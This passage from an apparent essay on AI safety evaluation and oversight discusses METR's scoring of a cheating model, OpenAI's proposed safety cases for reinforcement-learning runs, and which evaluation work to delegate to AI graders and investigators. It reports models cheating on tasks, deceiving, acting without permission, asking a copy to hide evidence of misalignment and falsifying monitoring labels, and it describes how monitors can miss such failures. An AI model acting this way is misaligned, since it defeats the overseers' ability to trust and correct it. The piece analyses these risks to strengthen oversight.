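| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same test. A grader with a stake in the result could choose among them without changing any transcripts. A company that wants to advertise its model would prefer 270 hours, and one that has to show its model is below a danger threshold would prefer 11.3.

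Fixing the rule in advance takes away this choice, but METR had a standard rule and still didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate what a model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR therefore relied on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

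### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. OpenAI wants this documentation to develop into full safety cases, but concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

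In the procedure 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation covers how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A second member of staff looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and the developer must be ready to pause all affected training if a new problem undermines the argument. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for example to generate data or grade other models, so that they can undo its effects.

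The proposal partly answers a criticism of earlier work on AI safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that later research mostly tries to justify a finished system. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only part of the argument. They warn that a case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms what its writers already believe. OpenAI's proposal applies during training, and the dissent report does some of what Haddon-Cave wanted from a "risk case". But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how the company later uses or releases a model, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make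 training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

Giving several managers a veto adds less protection than it seems to if they all read the same document. If three managers read it independently and each has a 50% chance of spotting a flaw in the argument, all three miss it 12.5% of the time. But if the automated tests never revealed the flaw, the document contains no evidence of it, so all three will miss it.

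The managers also work for the company, but internal review can still stop a release, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without permission. In that case, though, the company's tests had found the problem.

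Outside evaluators could provide a more independent check. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding them in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. METR says testing before release can't establish whether training has merely made a model better at evading the monitors, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's report. METR changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information. Embedded evaluators would get more access, but they would also need the right to publish. If they graded transcripts with the developer's own model, they might miss the same problems it does, even though they didn't share the company's interests.

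### Which tasks to delegate

The argument for giving an expert discretion is strongest for generating tests. AI systems can try far more ways of provoking misbehaviour than people can, and a person can confirm a reported failure by reading the transcript. If the developer keeps records that no agent can alter, as OpenAI recommends, the system can withhold a failure but not forge one, like the surgeon with the scan. But if a system reports no failures, there may have been none to find, or it may have searched badly. The principal can therefore let the system invent any test it likes, as long as it also runs a required set based on past incidents. She should treat a report of no failures as evidence only if she has measured how many planted flaws the system finds.

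Grading is worth delegating mainly because there is so much of it, and people can recheck a sample. If they reread 200 randomly chosen transcripts that an AI grader passed and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1.5% of its passes are wrong. This is good enough for common faults, but if one transcript in 10,000 shows a catastrophic failure, a sample of 200 has only a 2% chance of including it. People should therefore also reread the cases where different graders disagree.

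The principal should fix the scoring rule before the test and ask for the result under other plausible rules too. She shouldn't rely on a model to grade copies of itself. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, a model tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment, and Anthropic lists a case study in which models falsified monitoring labels.

The principal can also limit what a grader sees. OpenAI recommends hiding a model's written reasoning from automated graders during training, because otherwise the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would make it harder to monitor. Monitors whose judgements don't feed into training can still read it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule instead restricts what automated investigators can do. They can raise an alarm that halts work unless people clear it, but they can't clear it themselves. An overcautious investigator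 therefore causes delays, but one that fails to raise an alarm can still let something dangerous continue, so the principal has to test for missed alarms separately.

Choosing what to measure is harder to delegate. An AI system may think of failures that people have overlooked, just as OpenAI's staff overlooked some before they used the model built for long tasks. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that a flaw in a measure affects all later research that tries to improve results on it. The principal can limit the damage by letting the system add measures but not remove or replace existing ones. New measures then can't hide a bad result on an old one, although they may still distract researchers from it.

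Human developers face a similar temptation to choose convenient measures. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the industry to set capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

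An AI system's advantage is hardest to confirm when it weighs evidence. It can read thousands of results that no person has time for, but the principal can't easily tell whether it has combined them well. She can ask it for things that people can check, such as a list of the assumptions that several results share and an estimate of how the conclusion would change if each were false. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research that people have completed but the agents haven't seen, and on forecasts of related events. Good results would justify relying more on an agent's weighing of similar evidence, but less so when the evidence concerns a system unlike any before it.

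The final judgement includes deciding how much risk is acceptable in return for the benefits, a question on which the AI system has no special expertise. The answer depends on what the principal values, and the people exposed to the risk may not share the developer's answer. A mistake may also be irreversible. The principal therefore has good reason to make this decision herself, even if she delegates most of the work behind it.

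The right to approve a system gives a principal little control if she can't follow the safety case. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she would have formal authority while the system that wrote the case had real authority. She could choose to approve only cases that she or experts independent of the developer and its models can follow. This would sometimes delay or block a safe system, and the loss would grow as AI systems find better arguments that people don't understand.
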